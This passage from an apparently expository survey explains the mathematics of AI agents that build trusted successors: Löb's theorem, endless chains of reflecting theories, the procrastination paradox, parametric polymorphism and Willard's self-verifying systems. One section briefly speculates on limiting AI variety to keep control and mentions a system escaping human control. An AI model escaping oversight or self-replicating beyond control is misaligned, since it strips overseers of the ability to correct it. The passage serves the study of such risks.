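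A random number generator can't replace the partner. If a lone parent picks one of a thousand designs at random and knows that the result will be truthful, it must know that all thousand designs are truthful, since any of them might come up. By the theorem, each scores lower than the parent. But a parent with a trusted partner may know that the partner picked a truthful design without knowing which of the thousand are truthful.

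Alexander also notes a limit on the exception. If a single ancestor built both parents and can infer the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the theorem applies to the ancestor and the child. The child then scores lower than the ancestor, even if it scores higher than both parents. Two machines with a common maker therefore gain nothing over that maker by sharing secrets, unless one of them brings in something the maker could not have worked out, such as outside information. Alexander suggests that a similar law might rule out endless lines in which each machine is the only *grandparent* of the next.

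The exception removes an obstacle but does not show how two machines would design a better child. Alexander claims only that this argument does not rule out such a child.

### Whether the score measures intelligence

Alexander suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score, and does not claim that it is the one true measure of intelligence. The case for calling it intelligence is that naming larger ordinals takes new ideas. Anyone can go from ω to ω+1 and ω+2, but reaching ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that captures it. Reaching ω² takes another step of this kind, and reaching ε0 takes a more difficult one. Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder that no machine can climb completely. As with Kleene's notations, no program can list them all.

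This shows that the score rewards one kind of mathematical insight but ignores many others. Alexander notes that the score resembles the way proof theorists measure theories. Beklemishev and Pakhomov describe their usual measure, the proof-theoretic ordinal, as "not very sensitive". PA has the same ordinal with or without the added axiom that ordinary set theory is consistent, although the axiom makes the theory far stronger in other ways. *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) gives a general version of this result, due to Kreisel, in which adding any true Σ¹₁ sentences, which include every truth of arithmetic, to a suitable theory leaves its ordinal unchanged. An agent scored on a measure like this could solve many famous problems about whole numbers without raising its score.

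The score can also be too generous. Suppose a student has the code of a brilliant program for naming ordinals, and a reliable professor says that the program never makes a mistake. By the theorem, the student outscores the program if they draw the logical consequences, even if they have never named any large ordinal unaided. Alexander explicitly allows knowledge that rests on a professor's word. The score therefore depends on whom an agent can trust as well as on how well it thinks, and a parent's lead over its child may mean no more than the student's lead over the program.

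Other measures are available. Alexander (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, surveys several that are based on how fast certain functions grow.

### Copies, costs and faster children

Alexander accepts that a machine can print its own code and so build an endless line of identical copies. But it cannot know that a copy is truthful, because the theorem would then give the machine a higher score than the copy, and identical machines must have the same score. William Reinhardt had already shown in 1985 that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

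Alexander's 2013 paper constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly what its code is but doesn't know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had earlier proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, without knowing which code. A parent that can read its own source code is in the same position as Alexander's machine, so it can copy itself but cannot know that the copy is truthful.

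Another objection is that a parent may lack the resources to simulate a much more complex child. Alexander replies that the proof never requires a simulation. The parent only has to reason about the child's code, just as a programmer can combine two functions without running either. This is correct, but the parent may gain little this way. Until someone runs P, the parent knows that everything on the child's list is a notation but may have no idea what is on the list.

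Alexander accepts that the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, but concludes that without outside help the descendants' knowledge must degenerate. Alexander compares the descendants to the hydra in Kirby and Paris's mathematical game, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually. "Degenerate" is a strong word for this loss, since the descendants, like successors lower in a stack, may still do better than their ancestors at every practical task.

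### Restricting the variety of AI systems

Alexander draws some consequences for AI policy and labels them non-rigorous speculation. If machines need partners to produce better machines, people who want robust AI should build many different systems. People who fear losing control of AI should instead limit the variety, and in the extreme case build only one system or keep all systems isolated from each other. The theorem would then limit how far a single system could reproduce.

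The limit is a weak safety measure because it applies only to a system that builds only children it knows to be truthful, and a system that had escaped human control might not follow that rule. Even one that did could have a very long line of descendants, each faster than the last. The limit also holds only if the system gets no outside help, and a conversation with a mathematician might be enough to supply a larger ordinal. AI development already involves many agents, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) describes systems of them that are beginning to fork and collaborate at scale.

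The case for more variety also has a gap, because the exception depends on partners that hide their code from each other and still have good reason to trust one another. Building many different systems does not by itself provide that trust.

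## Which kinds of trust must end after finitely many steps, and which need not

Alexander's theorem rules out an endless line of machines only when each parent trusts its child about notations for ordinals. A parent that needs to trust only some of its child's claims about whole numbers can start a line that goes on forever. The goal determines which claims those are.

### Degrees of trust

Consistency and full soundness are opposite ends of a scale. A theory is *n-consistent* if it is consistent together with every true Πn sentence. Equivalently, it proves no false Σn sentence. The two conditions are equivalent because a theory contradicts a sentence exactly when it proves that sentence's negation, and the negations of true Πn sentences are, up to logical equivalence, the false Σn sentences. Plain consistency is the case n = 0.

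An n-consistent theory also proves no false Π(n+1) sentence. Such a sentence says that every number has some Σn property. If it is false, some number lacks the property, and a theory that proved the sentence would also prove the false Σn sentence that this number has it.

So a parent needs to know the following about its successor's theory:

- For "the reactor never overheats", which is Π1, consistency is enough.
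- For "the button gets pressed eventually" (Σ1) or "every request eventually gets a reply" (Π2), the parent needs 1-consistency.
- For "from some day on, the reactor never overheats again" (Σ2), it needs 2-consistency.
- To be ready for any goal that arithmetic can express, it needs uniform reflection, which covers every n at once.

This list assumes that a finite computation can determine whether the successor performs a given action. If the successor may search for proofs without limit before it acts, the same goal can move up a level, as in the button example below.

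### The naive chain is inconsistent

In the chains below, the first agent reasons in T_0, its successor in T_1, and so on. The subscript counts generations, not consistency statements as in Turing's progression. The obvious way to extend trust through endless generations is to let each T_n be PA plus the uniform reflection axioms for T_(n+1).

The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define all the lists of axioms at once, even though writing down T_0 requires T_1, which requires T_2, and so on without end. According to Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, any two solutions to a definition of this kind have the same theorems. One solution for the naive chain is to make every T_n inconsistent. An inconsistent T_{n+1} proves everything, so PA plus "whatever T_{n+1} proves is true" also proves everything, as the definition requires of T_n. Every solution has the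 same theorems as this one, so the theories in the naive chain are inconsistent.

There is also a direct proof from Löb's theorem. Let A be the sentence "for every n, T_n proves 0 = 1".

1. Suppose that PA proves A.
2. Each T_n contains PA, so T_n also proves A. In particular, T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1.
3. One of T_n's axioms is "if T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So T_n proves 0 = 1.
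4. This holds for every n, so A is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, and since PA is sound, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

The naive chain fails even if each theory asserts only that the next is consistent, because the axiom in line 3 is no stronger than that.

### An endless chain of sound theories

The repair is to make each link conditional on something that is true but that PA cannot prove. *ZFC* is the standard system of axioms for set theory. It is much stronger than PA, and nearly everyone believes it is consistent. In a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines T_n as PA plus one axiom:

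*If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent.*

For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) for every n. But PA cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof. This blocks the proof from Löb's theorem, because line 3 requires PA to prove that every T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)).

It remains to show that the theories are consistent.

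1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let k be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of T_k has a false "if" part, and PA can verify this. The axiom adds nothing, so T_k has the same theorems as PA.
3. Below k, the "if" parts are all true. So T_(k−1) amounts to PA + Con(PA), the theory before it adds the consistency of that, and so on. T_0 is PA with k consistency statements stacked on top.
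4. ZFC proves that every finite stack of this kind is consistent, so T_0 is consistent.
5. ZFC has now proved "if ZFC is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent". Turned round, this is "if T_0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
6. Leave ZFC, and suppose that T_0 really is inconsistent. Some number codes the contradiction, so ZFC proves that T_0 is inconsistent. By line 5 it then proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem makes it inconsistent.

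So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is too. T_0 proves the Π1 sentence Con(T_1), and a consistent theory of this kind proves no false Π1 sentence, so T_1 is also consistent. Repeating the argument shows that each later theory is consistent. The extra axiom of each theory is therefore true, so every theory in the chain is sound.

The proof also shows why the descent is endless. If the first contradiction in ZFC had the code 1,000, T_0 would be a stack of 1,000 levels and the descent would end after 1,000 steps. There is no such contradiction, so no ordinary number gives the height of the stack. In a nonstandard model that contains a "proof" of 0 = 1 in ZFC, the height is a nonstandard number, and subtracting 1 from it any finite number of times never reaches an ordinary number.

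Fallenstein remarks that essentially the same trick works without ZFC if the condition mentions a contradiction in T_0 itself. A designer then only has to believe that every finite stack of consistency statements over PA is consistent.

### What this chain gives an agent

Suppose the goal is that the reactor never overheats. Agent n does a short calculation to check that the number n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, and concludes that T_(n+1) is consistent. Its successor acts only when it has a proof in T_(n+1) that its action is safe. These safety claims are Π1 sentences, and any Π1 sentence that T_(n+1) proves is true if T_(n+1) is consistent, so agent n can build the successor. The successor does the same with n + 1 in place of n. No agent runs out of levels, and the code only has to change by using a larger number.

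The theories do get weaker, since T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)) and T_(n+1) does not. But every theory in the chain still proves that PA is consistent. Each theory also proves that the next one is consistent and that the next one proves Con(PA), so it proves that PA + Con(PA) is consistent too. Repeating this argument shows that every agent in the line, however late, can prove all the consistency statements from the finite stages of Turing's progression.

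Fallenstein also points out that the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals can never increase along the chain, so they must eventually stay the same. The note conjectures that they all equal PA's ordinal, ε0. Kreisel showed that, on the usual measure, adding true arithmetical axioms to a theory doesn't change its ordinal. Each T_n is PA plus a true axiom, so the conjecture holds on that measure. Consistency strength can therefore decrease forever while the ordinal stays the same.

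Goals that don't contain the word "never" can also have the right form. Fallenstein and Soares apply the chain to agents that maximise discounted utility, where each moment has a utility between 0 and 1 and later moments count for less. The agent needs a proof that a new action is at least as good as the fallback. This can be written as a Π1 sentence about all pairs of times. For each pair, the new action gets its actual utility up to the first time and the highest possible utility afterwards, while the fallback gets its actual utility up to the second time and zero afterwards. The new action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when its total is at least as high for every pair, and a computer can check each pair if the utilities and weights are computable fractions.

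Discounting also resolves the procrastination paradox. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a moment has utility 1 once someone has pressed the button, then pressing it now is worth 1. A plan that leaves it unpressed for the first two moments is worth at most 1/4. Checking those two moments is therefore enough to refute the claim that waiting forever is as good as pressing now, so a sound theory never proves it.

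### Chains that PA can verify as a whole

Logicians had found endless chains long before the workshop. Gaifman had asked whether a program could list one, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved that it could. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states their theorem in two parts. The first is that there is a computable sequence of sound theories extending PA in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. The second is that there is no such sequence, even if the theories need only be consistent, for which PA proves the single sentence "for every n, T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent".

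The second part follows from the proof that ruled out the naive chain, provided PA also proves that every T_n contains PA. That proof used only the fact that PA could verify every link at once, not the definition of the theories.

An early agent can still learn a good deal about its distant descendants if we change the definition slightly. For a similar chain, *Waterfall Truth Predicates* suggests making the condition on n that no number *up to* n codes a contradiction in ZFC. If there were a contradiction, all the theories from that point on would be plain PA. PA can now prove that whenever T_n is consistent, T_(n+1) is too, because either T_n proves it or both theories amount to PA. By induction, T_0 proves that every later theory is consistent.

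The first agent can therefore prove that no agent reasoning in any of these theories will act on a false proof of safety. But it cannot prove that each agent can license the next. Since T_0 proves that PA is consistent, it could rule out such a failure only by proving that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that T_0 is consistent, so T_0 would then prove its own consistency. This gap is tolerable for a goal like the reactor's, because a descendant that cannot license a successor falls back on the harmless default.

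The gap does mean the chain fails the test drawn from Weaver's objection, because the designers have a good argument that T_0 is consistent but the first agent does not.

### Full reflection produces false theorems

The same device works if we replace consistency with uniform reflection, so that T_n has the reflection axioms for T_(n+1) unless n codes a contradiction in set theory. Visser (1988) studied a chain of this kind in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*. Herreshoff later found one for self-modifying agents, which appears in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Such theories interested Visser because they "rest on presumption". Each theory has axioms stating that the next is reliable, and the chain has no last theory to support the others.

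These theories are consistent for the same reason as Fallenstein's. If ZFC were inconsistent, T_0 would be an ordinary finite stack, PA+k, which ZFC proves consistent. The rest of the argument is the same.

But the theories are not sound. Let B be the sentence "for every n, T_n proves that ZFC is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and take any n.
2. If n codes a contradiction in ZFC, T_n can check this, so it proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
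3. If not, T_n has the reflection axioms for T_(n+1). By line 1, T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves that ZFC is inconsistent. By reflection, T_n then proves that ZFC is inconsistent.
4. So B is true.

As before, PA can carry this out, and B then follows by Löb's theorem. Every theory in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, this Σ1 sentence is false, so none of the theories is 1-consistent. They are also ω-inconsistent, because each proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, but also proves, for each particular number, that it does not.

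Fallenstein's theories escape in line 3. Knowing that T_(n+1) is consistent lets T_n accept only its Π1 theorems, and "ZFC is inconsistent" is Σ1.

An agent in Herreshoff's chain has the same false belief as the agent with the bad set theory axiom in the discussion of autonomous progressions, though nobody gave it that axiom directly. Its theory is consistent, so its Π1 theorems are all true and it would look after the reactor perfectly well. An agent in Fallenstein's chain would too, without proving the false theorems. The extra trust in Herreshoff's chain matters only for other goals, where it can mislead the agent.

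Replacing provability with truth gives a similar result. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an infinite sequence of truth predicates, each applying to sentences that contain only later ones. The same condition about ZFC seems to keep the theory consistent, but the theory is unsound because of *Yablo's paradox*, an infinite list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are false. The theory refutes every sentence on the list, but if they were all false, each would be true.

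### The agents who never press the button

No infinite chain with full reflection can avoid false theorems, by a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. The ordinary numbers are therefore not a model of any of them, so each theory has a false theorem.

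We can prove this, for a chain that a program can list, by giving each theory T_n to agent n in the procrastination paradox. Agent n waits if T_n proves that a later agent will press the button. Otherwise, it presses the button itself. Let S(n) be the sentence "agent n or some later agent presses the button".

1. T_n proves S(n+1). Reasoning in T_n, either agent n+1 presses the button or it has a proof of S(n+2) in T_(n+1). In the first case S(n+1) holds. In the second, S(n+2) holds because T_(n+1) is sound, and S(n+1) follows.
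2. This is true for every n. So every agent has a proof that a later agent will press the button, and every agent waits.
3. Nobody presses the button. Each S(n) is false, and each T_n has proved a false sentence.

Line 1 uses the soundness of T_(n+1) only for the sentence S(n+2). In this idealised story, an agent presses the button if no number codes the proof it is looking for, which is a Π1 condition. S(n+2) is the claim that some agent meets this condition, so it is Σ2. The argument therefore requires only that each theory prove the 2-consistency of the next, and its conclusion is that none of the theories is 2-consistent.

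### Why 2-consistency is the limit

Pakhomov and Walsh prove this limit in another way, by showing that there is no computable sequence of theories extending elementary arithmetic (EA) in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists. The proof shows that EA + D would prove its own consistency.

1. Assume D, and take a chain T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. Remove T_0.
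2. "Each remaining theory proves the 2-consistency of the next" is a true Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a proof.
3. T_0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent together with this Π2 sentence.
4. T_0 also proves that T_1 is 2-consistent. Adding the sentence from line 2 therefore gives a consistent theory that proves D, with the shortened chain as the example.
5. That theory contains EA, so EA + D is consistent.

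We derived the consistency of EA + D from D using only elementary reasoning. By Gödel's second theorem, EA + D is inconsistent, so D is false.

Line 3 is why the limit lies at 2. The statement that a computable chain never ends is Π2, and a theory that is only 1-consistent can belong to an endless chain and still prove that the chain ends.

### Chains for goals that must eventually be met

For 1-consistency, endless computable chains exist. Pakhomov and Walsh build one from a countdown like the one in Fallenstein's chain. Let IΣ2 be PA with induction restricted to Σ2 properties. T_n is EA plus the axiom that there is a number p such that p codes an IΣ2 proof of a false Σ1 sentence and the theory reached from EA by adding 1-consistency statements p − n times is 1-consistent.

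IΣ2 is sound, so there is no such p. EA can check each number up to n, so T_n can prove that p is greater than n. Then p − n is one more than p − (n+1), so T_n has one more round of 1-consistency than T_(n+1) and can prove that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent. The first part of the axiom is a false Σ2 sentence, but Pakhomov and Walsh use a version of Gödel's second theorem for 1-consistency to show that it leads to no false Σ1 theorems.

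A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids even the false Σ2 axiom. In the case relevant here, the program for T_n starts with PA and examines the first n proofs in a stronger theory. This theory states that 1-consistency statements can be added to PA any finite number of times. Whenever one of the proofs ends in a Σ1 sentence, the program searches for a number that makes the sentence true. When it has found them all, it adds the axiom "T_(n+1) is 1-consistent". The stronger theory is sound, so every search succeeds. An argument like Fallenstein's shows that the new axioms are all true, so every theory in the chain is sound.

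These chains seem to conflict with the button argument. Suppose each agent has a time limit and presses the button when its time runs out, unless it has found the argument for waiting. A finite computation then settles what each agent does, so "somebody presses the button" is only Σ1, and 1-consistency is enough for line 1. If every agent found the argument in time, nobody would press the button, and the theories would prove a false Σ1 sentence.

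So some agents must run out of time. To find the argument for waiting, agent n first needs a proof that T_(n+1) is 1-consistent. If PA proves that a function f always gives a finite limit, then the agents in a chain of 1-consistent theories extending PA cannot all find these proofs well within f(n) steps. In Łełyk and Walsh's construction, the delay arises because the program for T_n lists the crucial axiom only after its searches end, and PA cannot prove a bound on how long they will take.

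This makes the chain nearly useless to a real agent whose goal is that something eventually happens. Its descendants could in principle license successors forever, but some would need longer to find the proof than any practical deadline allows. Giving the goal a deadline, such as "the button gets pressed by Friday", would be better. Consistency is then enough, and Fallenstein's chain easily provides it.

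### Chains that no program can list

The result that rules out infinite 2-consistency chains applies only to chains that a program can list. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether there is an infinite chain that a program could list if given extra information, such as which programs halt. In 2021 Walsh listed a version of this question as still open.

Łełyk and Walsh found that whether a chain of theories must end depends on how one describes the chain. If the chain is computable, T_n can prove which theory comes next. If the chain is more complex, T_n can refer to the next theory only through a description, of which there are several kinds.

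One way to describe a chain is to specify, for each n, which sentences are axioms of T_n. There is an infinite chain in which each theory proves the next 2-consistent and which has a Π1 description of this kind. A program could apply that description if it had access to a list of which programs halt. The description can't be Σ1, because a program could then list the chain, and no program can list such a chain.

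Another kind of description gives, for each n, the number of a program that lists the axioms of T_n. If T_n has to prove "whichever program comes next, its theory is 2-consistent", then no Σ2 description works. This rules out every chain that a program could produce if it could look up which programs halt. A Π2 description does work. Łełyk and Walsh also consider requiring T_n to prove 2-consistency for the theory of the next program, identified by its actual number instead of by the description. Σ2 descriptions fail here too, at least if each theory proves that there is a next program.

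The last reading is closest to the position of a parent that has its successor's source code. The positive result for lists of axioms doesn't help such a parent. Each theory in that chain is a base theory with one extra true sentence, and a short program could list its axioms. But the parent knows the successor's theory to be 2-consistent only under the complicated description. To use that knowledge, it would have to prove that the successor's program lists only axioms that fit the description. If every parent could do so, the short programs would form a computable chain for 2-consistency, but no such chain exists. So eventually some parent will have a good successor but be unable to prove that the successor's code matches the theory the parent trusts.

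### Trust that always ends

For theories that also cover sets of numbers, one kind of trust cannot form an endless chain, however the chain is described. A Π¹₁ sentence may begin with "for every set of numbers", and "this ordering has no infinite descent" is an example. A theory is *Π¹₁-sound* if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. The usual base theory here is *ACA0*, which proves the same sentences about numbers as PA. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories extending ACA0 in which each theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next.

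The proof has the same steps as the one for 2-consistency, but ACA0 can quantify over arbitrary sets, and a set can code a sequence of theories, even one that no program can list. "There is an endless chain starting from T_1" is therefore a Σ¹₁ sentence. Π¹₁-soundness makes T_0 compatible with every true sentence of this form, so, as before, removing the first theory leads to a consistency proof that Gödel's theorem rules out.

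Since every descent ends, each Π¹₁-sound theory has an ordinal rank, which measures how far one can descend from it. Adding Π¹₁ reflection to ACA0 α times gives a theory of rank α with the proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α. For theories with slightly stronger axioms about sets, Pakhomov and Walsh show that the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. A stack indexed by ordinals is therefore the best possible for this kind of trust. An agent needs this trust if it must rely on its successor's judgement that an ordinal notation is genuine, as an agent that follows Kreisel's rule would.

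This result may also explain why endless chains look so strange. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, observes that every known endless descent in consistency strength uses self-reference or a similar trick. The theories mathematicians work with, from weak arithmetic to strong set theory, seem to form a scale on which every descent ends. Walsh quotes a description of this pattern as "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Pakhomov and Walsh point out that, in practice, a proof that a theory is consistent often also shows that it is Π¹₁-sound. If natural theories usually support this stronger kind of trust, we should expect them not to form endless chains.

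Fallenstein's axioms are true, and an agent doesn't need its axioms to be natural. But the designer has to invent them for this purpose, and an agent that started with PA or ZFC would have no reason to arrive at them.

In the table, "inferred" marks conclusions that follow from the arguments above but are not stated as theorems in the works cited.

| Goal | Example | What the parent must prove about the next theory | Is an endless chain possible? |
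|---|---|---|---|
| Something never happens (Π1) | The reactor never overheats | Consistency | Yes, with sound theories |
| Discounted utility is at least the fallback's (Π1) | Pressing the button soon | Consistency | Yes, with sound theories |
| Something happens by a deadline | The button gets pressed by Friday | Consistency (inferred) | Yes, with sound theories (inferred) |
| Something eventually happens, once (Σ1) or for every request (Π2) | A server eventually replies | 1-consistency | Yes, and the theories can be sound (inferred). No, if every parent must find its proof within a limit that PA can prove finite (inferred) |
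| The same, but agents search for proofs without limit before acting (Σ2) | The agents with the button | 2-consistency (inferred) | No chain that a program can list |
| Something holds from some time on (Σ2) | After some day, the reactor never overheats again | 2-consistency | No chain that a program can list |
| Any goal that arithmetic can express | | Uniform reflection | Only with theories that prove false sentences |
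| A claim about all sets of numbers (Π¹₁) | An ordinal notation is genuine | Π¹₁-soundness | No |

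## Keeping the same theory: an unknown step counter, and proof assistants that verify themselves

In the endless chains above, each agent's theory is weaker than its parent's. Fallenstein also found a scheme in which every agent in the line uses the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for a function that works unchanged for every type of input. In this scheme, the same proof must work for every value of an unknown number.

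### A theory with an unknown number in it

The theory T_κ consists of PA, a new constant κ (kappa) and a list of new axioms. κ stands for some whole number, but no axiom determines which. For every formula φ(κ, x), T_κ has the axiom

*if κ > 0, then for every number x, if T_κ proves φ(κ, x), then φ(κ − 1, x).*

This is uniform reflection for T_κ, stated in T_κ itself, except that it applies only if κ is not 0 and yields the conclusion for κ − 1 instead of κ. The diagonal lemma lets the axioms refer to the theory they belong to.

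If PA is sound, every theorem of T_κ is true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number.

1. Let κ be 0. The new axioms then have a false "if" part, so they hold, and all theorems of T_κ are true.
2. Suppose all theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(κ, x), then φ(n, x) is true by the supposition. Since n is κ − 1, this is what the new axiom asserts, so all the axioms hold and all theorems are true when κ is n + 1.

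Fixing the value of κ gives back the finite stack. If we add the axiom κ = 0, we get PA. With κ = 1, the new axioms give uniform reflection for PA, so the theory amounts to PA+1. With κ = 2, we can apply the new axioms to formulas of the form "if κ = 1, then φ", which T_κ proves whenever PA+1 proves φ. This gives uniform reflection for PA+1, and so on up the stack.

An agent that uses T_κ doesn't know which level it is on, so its proofs have to be valid at every level, including level 0. A theorem that doesn't mention κ is therefore already a theorem of PA. For example, T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent", but it doesn't prove that PA is consistent.

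### Three generations with one theory

Suppose a line of agents runs a reactor, with a new agent each day. Let safe(d, m) mean that the reactor does not overheat during the m days starting on day d. The agent on day d performs an action only if T_κ proves that the action makes safe(d, κ) true. If it finds no such proof, it shuts the reactor down, which is always safe.

1. On day 0, agent A0 considers keeping the reactor at low power and building A1 for tomorrow. It first checks that low power is safe today. If κ is 0, safe(0, κ) covers no days and holds trivially. If κ is greater than 0, A0 reasons that A1 will either shut the reactor down or act on a proof in T_κ that its action makes safe(1, κ) true. By the new axiom, safe(1, κ − 1) is then true. Today and the κ − 1 days from tomorrow make κ days in all, so safe(0, κ) holds, and A0 builds A1.
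2. On day 1, A1 uses the same argument with the dates moved by one, and builds A2.
3. On day 2, A2 finds that a pump is wearing out. T_κ easily proves that shutting down is safe for κ days, so A2 shuts the reactor down. It could also have built A3.

| Value of κ | Days A0's proof covers | Days A1's proof covers | Days A2's proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
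| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

If κ is 3, A0 needs A1 to keep the reactor safe only on days 1 and 2. A1's proof also covers day 3, but A0 doesn't need that and cannot rely on it. Each agent trusts its successor a little less far than the successor trusts itself, yet they all use the same theory and the same rule.

The designers know that A0's theorem is true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the reactor is safe forever. A0 generally cannot prove this, because the statement does not mention κ, and A0 can prove such statements only if PA can.

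### Why κ has to stay unknown

Löb's theorem applies to T_κ but causes no problem, because its proof needs the assumption that if a sentence is provable, that *same* sentence is true. The axioms of T_κ supply only a shifted version, in which κ is replaced by κ − 1. For example, if T_κ proves "κ = 0" and κ is greater than 0, then κ − 1 = 0, so κ is 1. T_κ can therefore prove "if κ = 0 is provable, then κ is at most 1". If it could prove "if κ = 0 is provable, then κ = 0", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove κ = 0.

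The designers also can't give the agents a theory that includes κ > 0 and has the same kind of reflection axioms for all of itself. That theory would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

### What parametric polymorphism leaves unsolved

The goal has to make sense when we cut it off after κ steps, and "the button gets pressed eventually" does not. A parent would have to prove it even for κ = 0, when the axioms provide no reason to trust a successor. The parent therefore has to press the button itself, which avoids the procrastination paradox but also prevents useful delegation. "The button gets pressed by Friday" works because failure would occur on a particular day. In the discussion under *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant mentions a stronger version for goals that must be met eventually but leave the agent some time to choose a deadline,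 though some goals are still difficult to express in that version.

The same participant explains that these agents think they may be inconsistent after step κ, but don't mind because they don't care what happens after that. An agent running a reactor still cannot ignore a meltdown on day 1,000, because its proof has to work for every value of κ, and "safe for κ days" would be false for κ = 1,001.

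The cut-off is a bigger problem when an agent weighs losses against gains. According to the post, an agent could not prove useful bounds on its expected utility if that utility depended only on the first κ steps and the agent knew nothing about κ. Suppose each step is a day, and a repair costs money today but saves more next week. If κ is 3, the agent counts the expense but not the savings, so it can't prove that the repair is worthwhile for every κ.

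The post let κ stand for an ordinal to try to remove the belief that the line effectively ends. The author later withdrew the proposal because the proof needs κ − 1, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor.

### Willard's theories, which assert their own consistency

The computer scientist Dan Willard found a different way around Gödel's theorem. His *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) constructs consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Each contains an axiom, based on an idea of Kleene's, that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the other axioms together with the axiom itself.

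Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent. Willard's theories avoid this because they prove less arithmetic. They can express "x times y is z", but they can't prove that every two numbers *have* a product. This matters because, roughly, Gödel's argument needs the theory to prove facts about codes of proofs much longer than the ones it starts with. Squaring 2 ten times gives a number with 309 digits, but doubling it ten times gives only 2,048. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't reach such large codes in so few steps.

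*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes how much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency. The amount depends on which kind of proof the consistency statement covers. Ordinary proofs use lemmas: after proving A and "if A, then B", one may conclude B. The method of *semantic tableaux* breaks the negation of the conclusion into smaller parts until each case contradicts itself. It doesn't use lemmas, so its proofs can be far longer.

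| What the theory can prove always has a result | Can it prove that no ordinary proof of 0 = 1 exists? | Can it prove that no tableau proof of 0 = 1 exists? |
|---|---|---|
| None of x + 1, x + y and x × y | Yes, in some theories | Yes, in some theories |
| x + 1 and x + y, but not x × y | No | Yes, in some theories |
| All three | No | No |

Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Willard and others proved the negative answers, which hold for natural theories that meet some mild conditions. The gap between the positive and negative results is small. Willard (2020) shows in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* that even the tableau theories lose their special status if every sentence of the form "A or not A" becomes a logical axiom. Such axioms let a proof split into the cases A and not-A, which serves much the same purpose as a lemma.

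These theories can still prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, once we rewrite the theorems with operations such as subtraction and division that never produce a larger number. In one version, from slides by Willard (2020), the theory has an axiom for each Π1 sentence Φ, stating that if PA proves Φ, then Φ holds. When Φ is 0 = 1, the axiom states that PA is consistent. So an agent with this theory trusts PA on Π1 sentences, although PA can do much more arithmetic.

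Full reflection is still impossible even without addition and multiplication. Willard's substitute resembles Fallenstein's. If the theory proves a sentence, it may conclude that the sentence holds when each "for every" covers only numbers up to x, provided x is *tangible*. In one version, x is tangible if some number is larger than x + 1, and in another, if some number is larger than x². An agent could therefore trust an equal's proof that the reactor never overheats, but only up to a tangible date.

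Willard's theories are too weak for most agents, because a parent has to verify its successor's program, and a theory that cannot prove that n² always exists cannot prove that a program with a running time of n² always finishes. Willard calls the theories awkward in some serious respects. Their purpose is to help explain how people find the motivation to think if no reasonable system can be confident of its own consistency. Willard's answer is an "almost instinctive form of faith", which enters the theory as an axiom. A designer who adds such an axiom has to show from outside the theory that it does no harm, just as the designer of T_κ does.

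### Reflection in a proof assistant

*Proof assistants* are programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step. Several have partly verified themselves, which raises the same problem in working software.

HOL4 and HOL Light use *higher-order logic*, or HOL, in which every object has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, gave HOL4 a reflection principle. They distinguish *inner HOL*, the logic they study, from *outer HOL*, the logic in which they study it. The principle has the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

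1. Earlier work by Ramana Kumar and others had proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is sound. Whatever it proves is true in all of its models.
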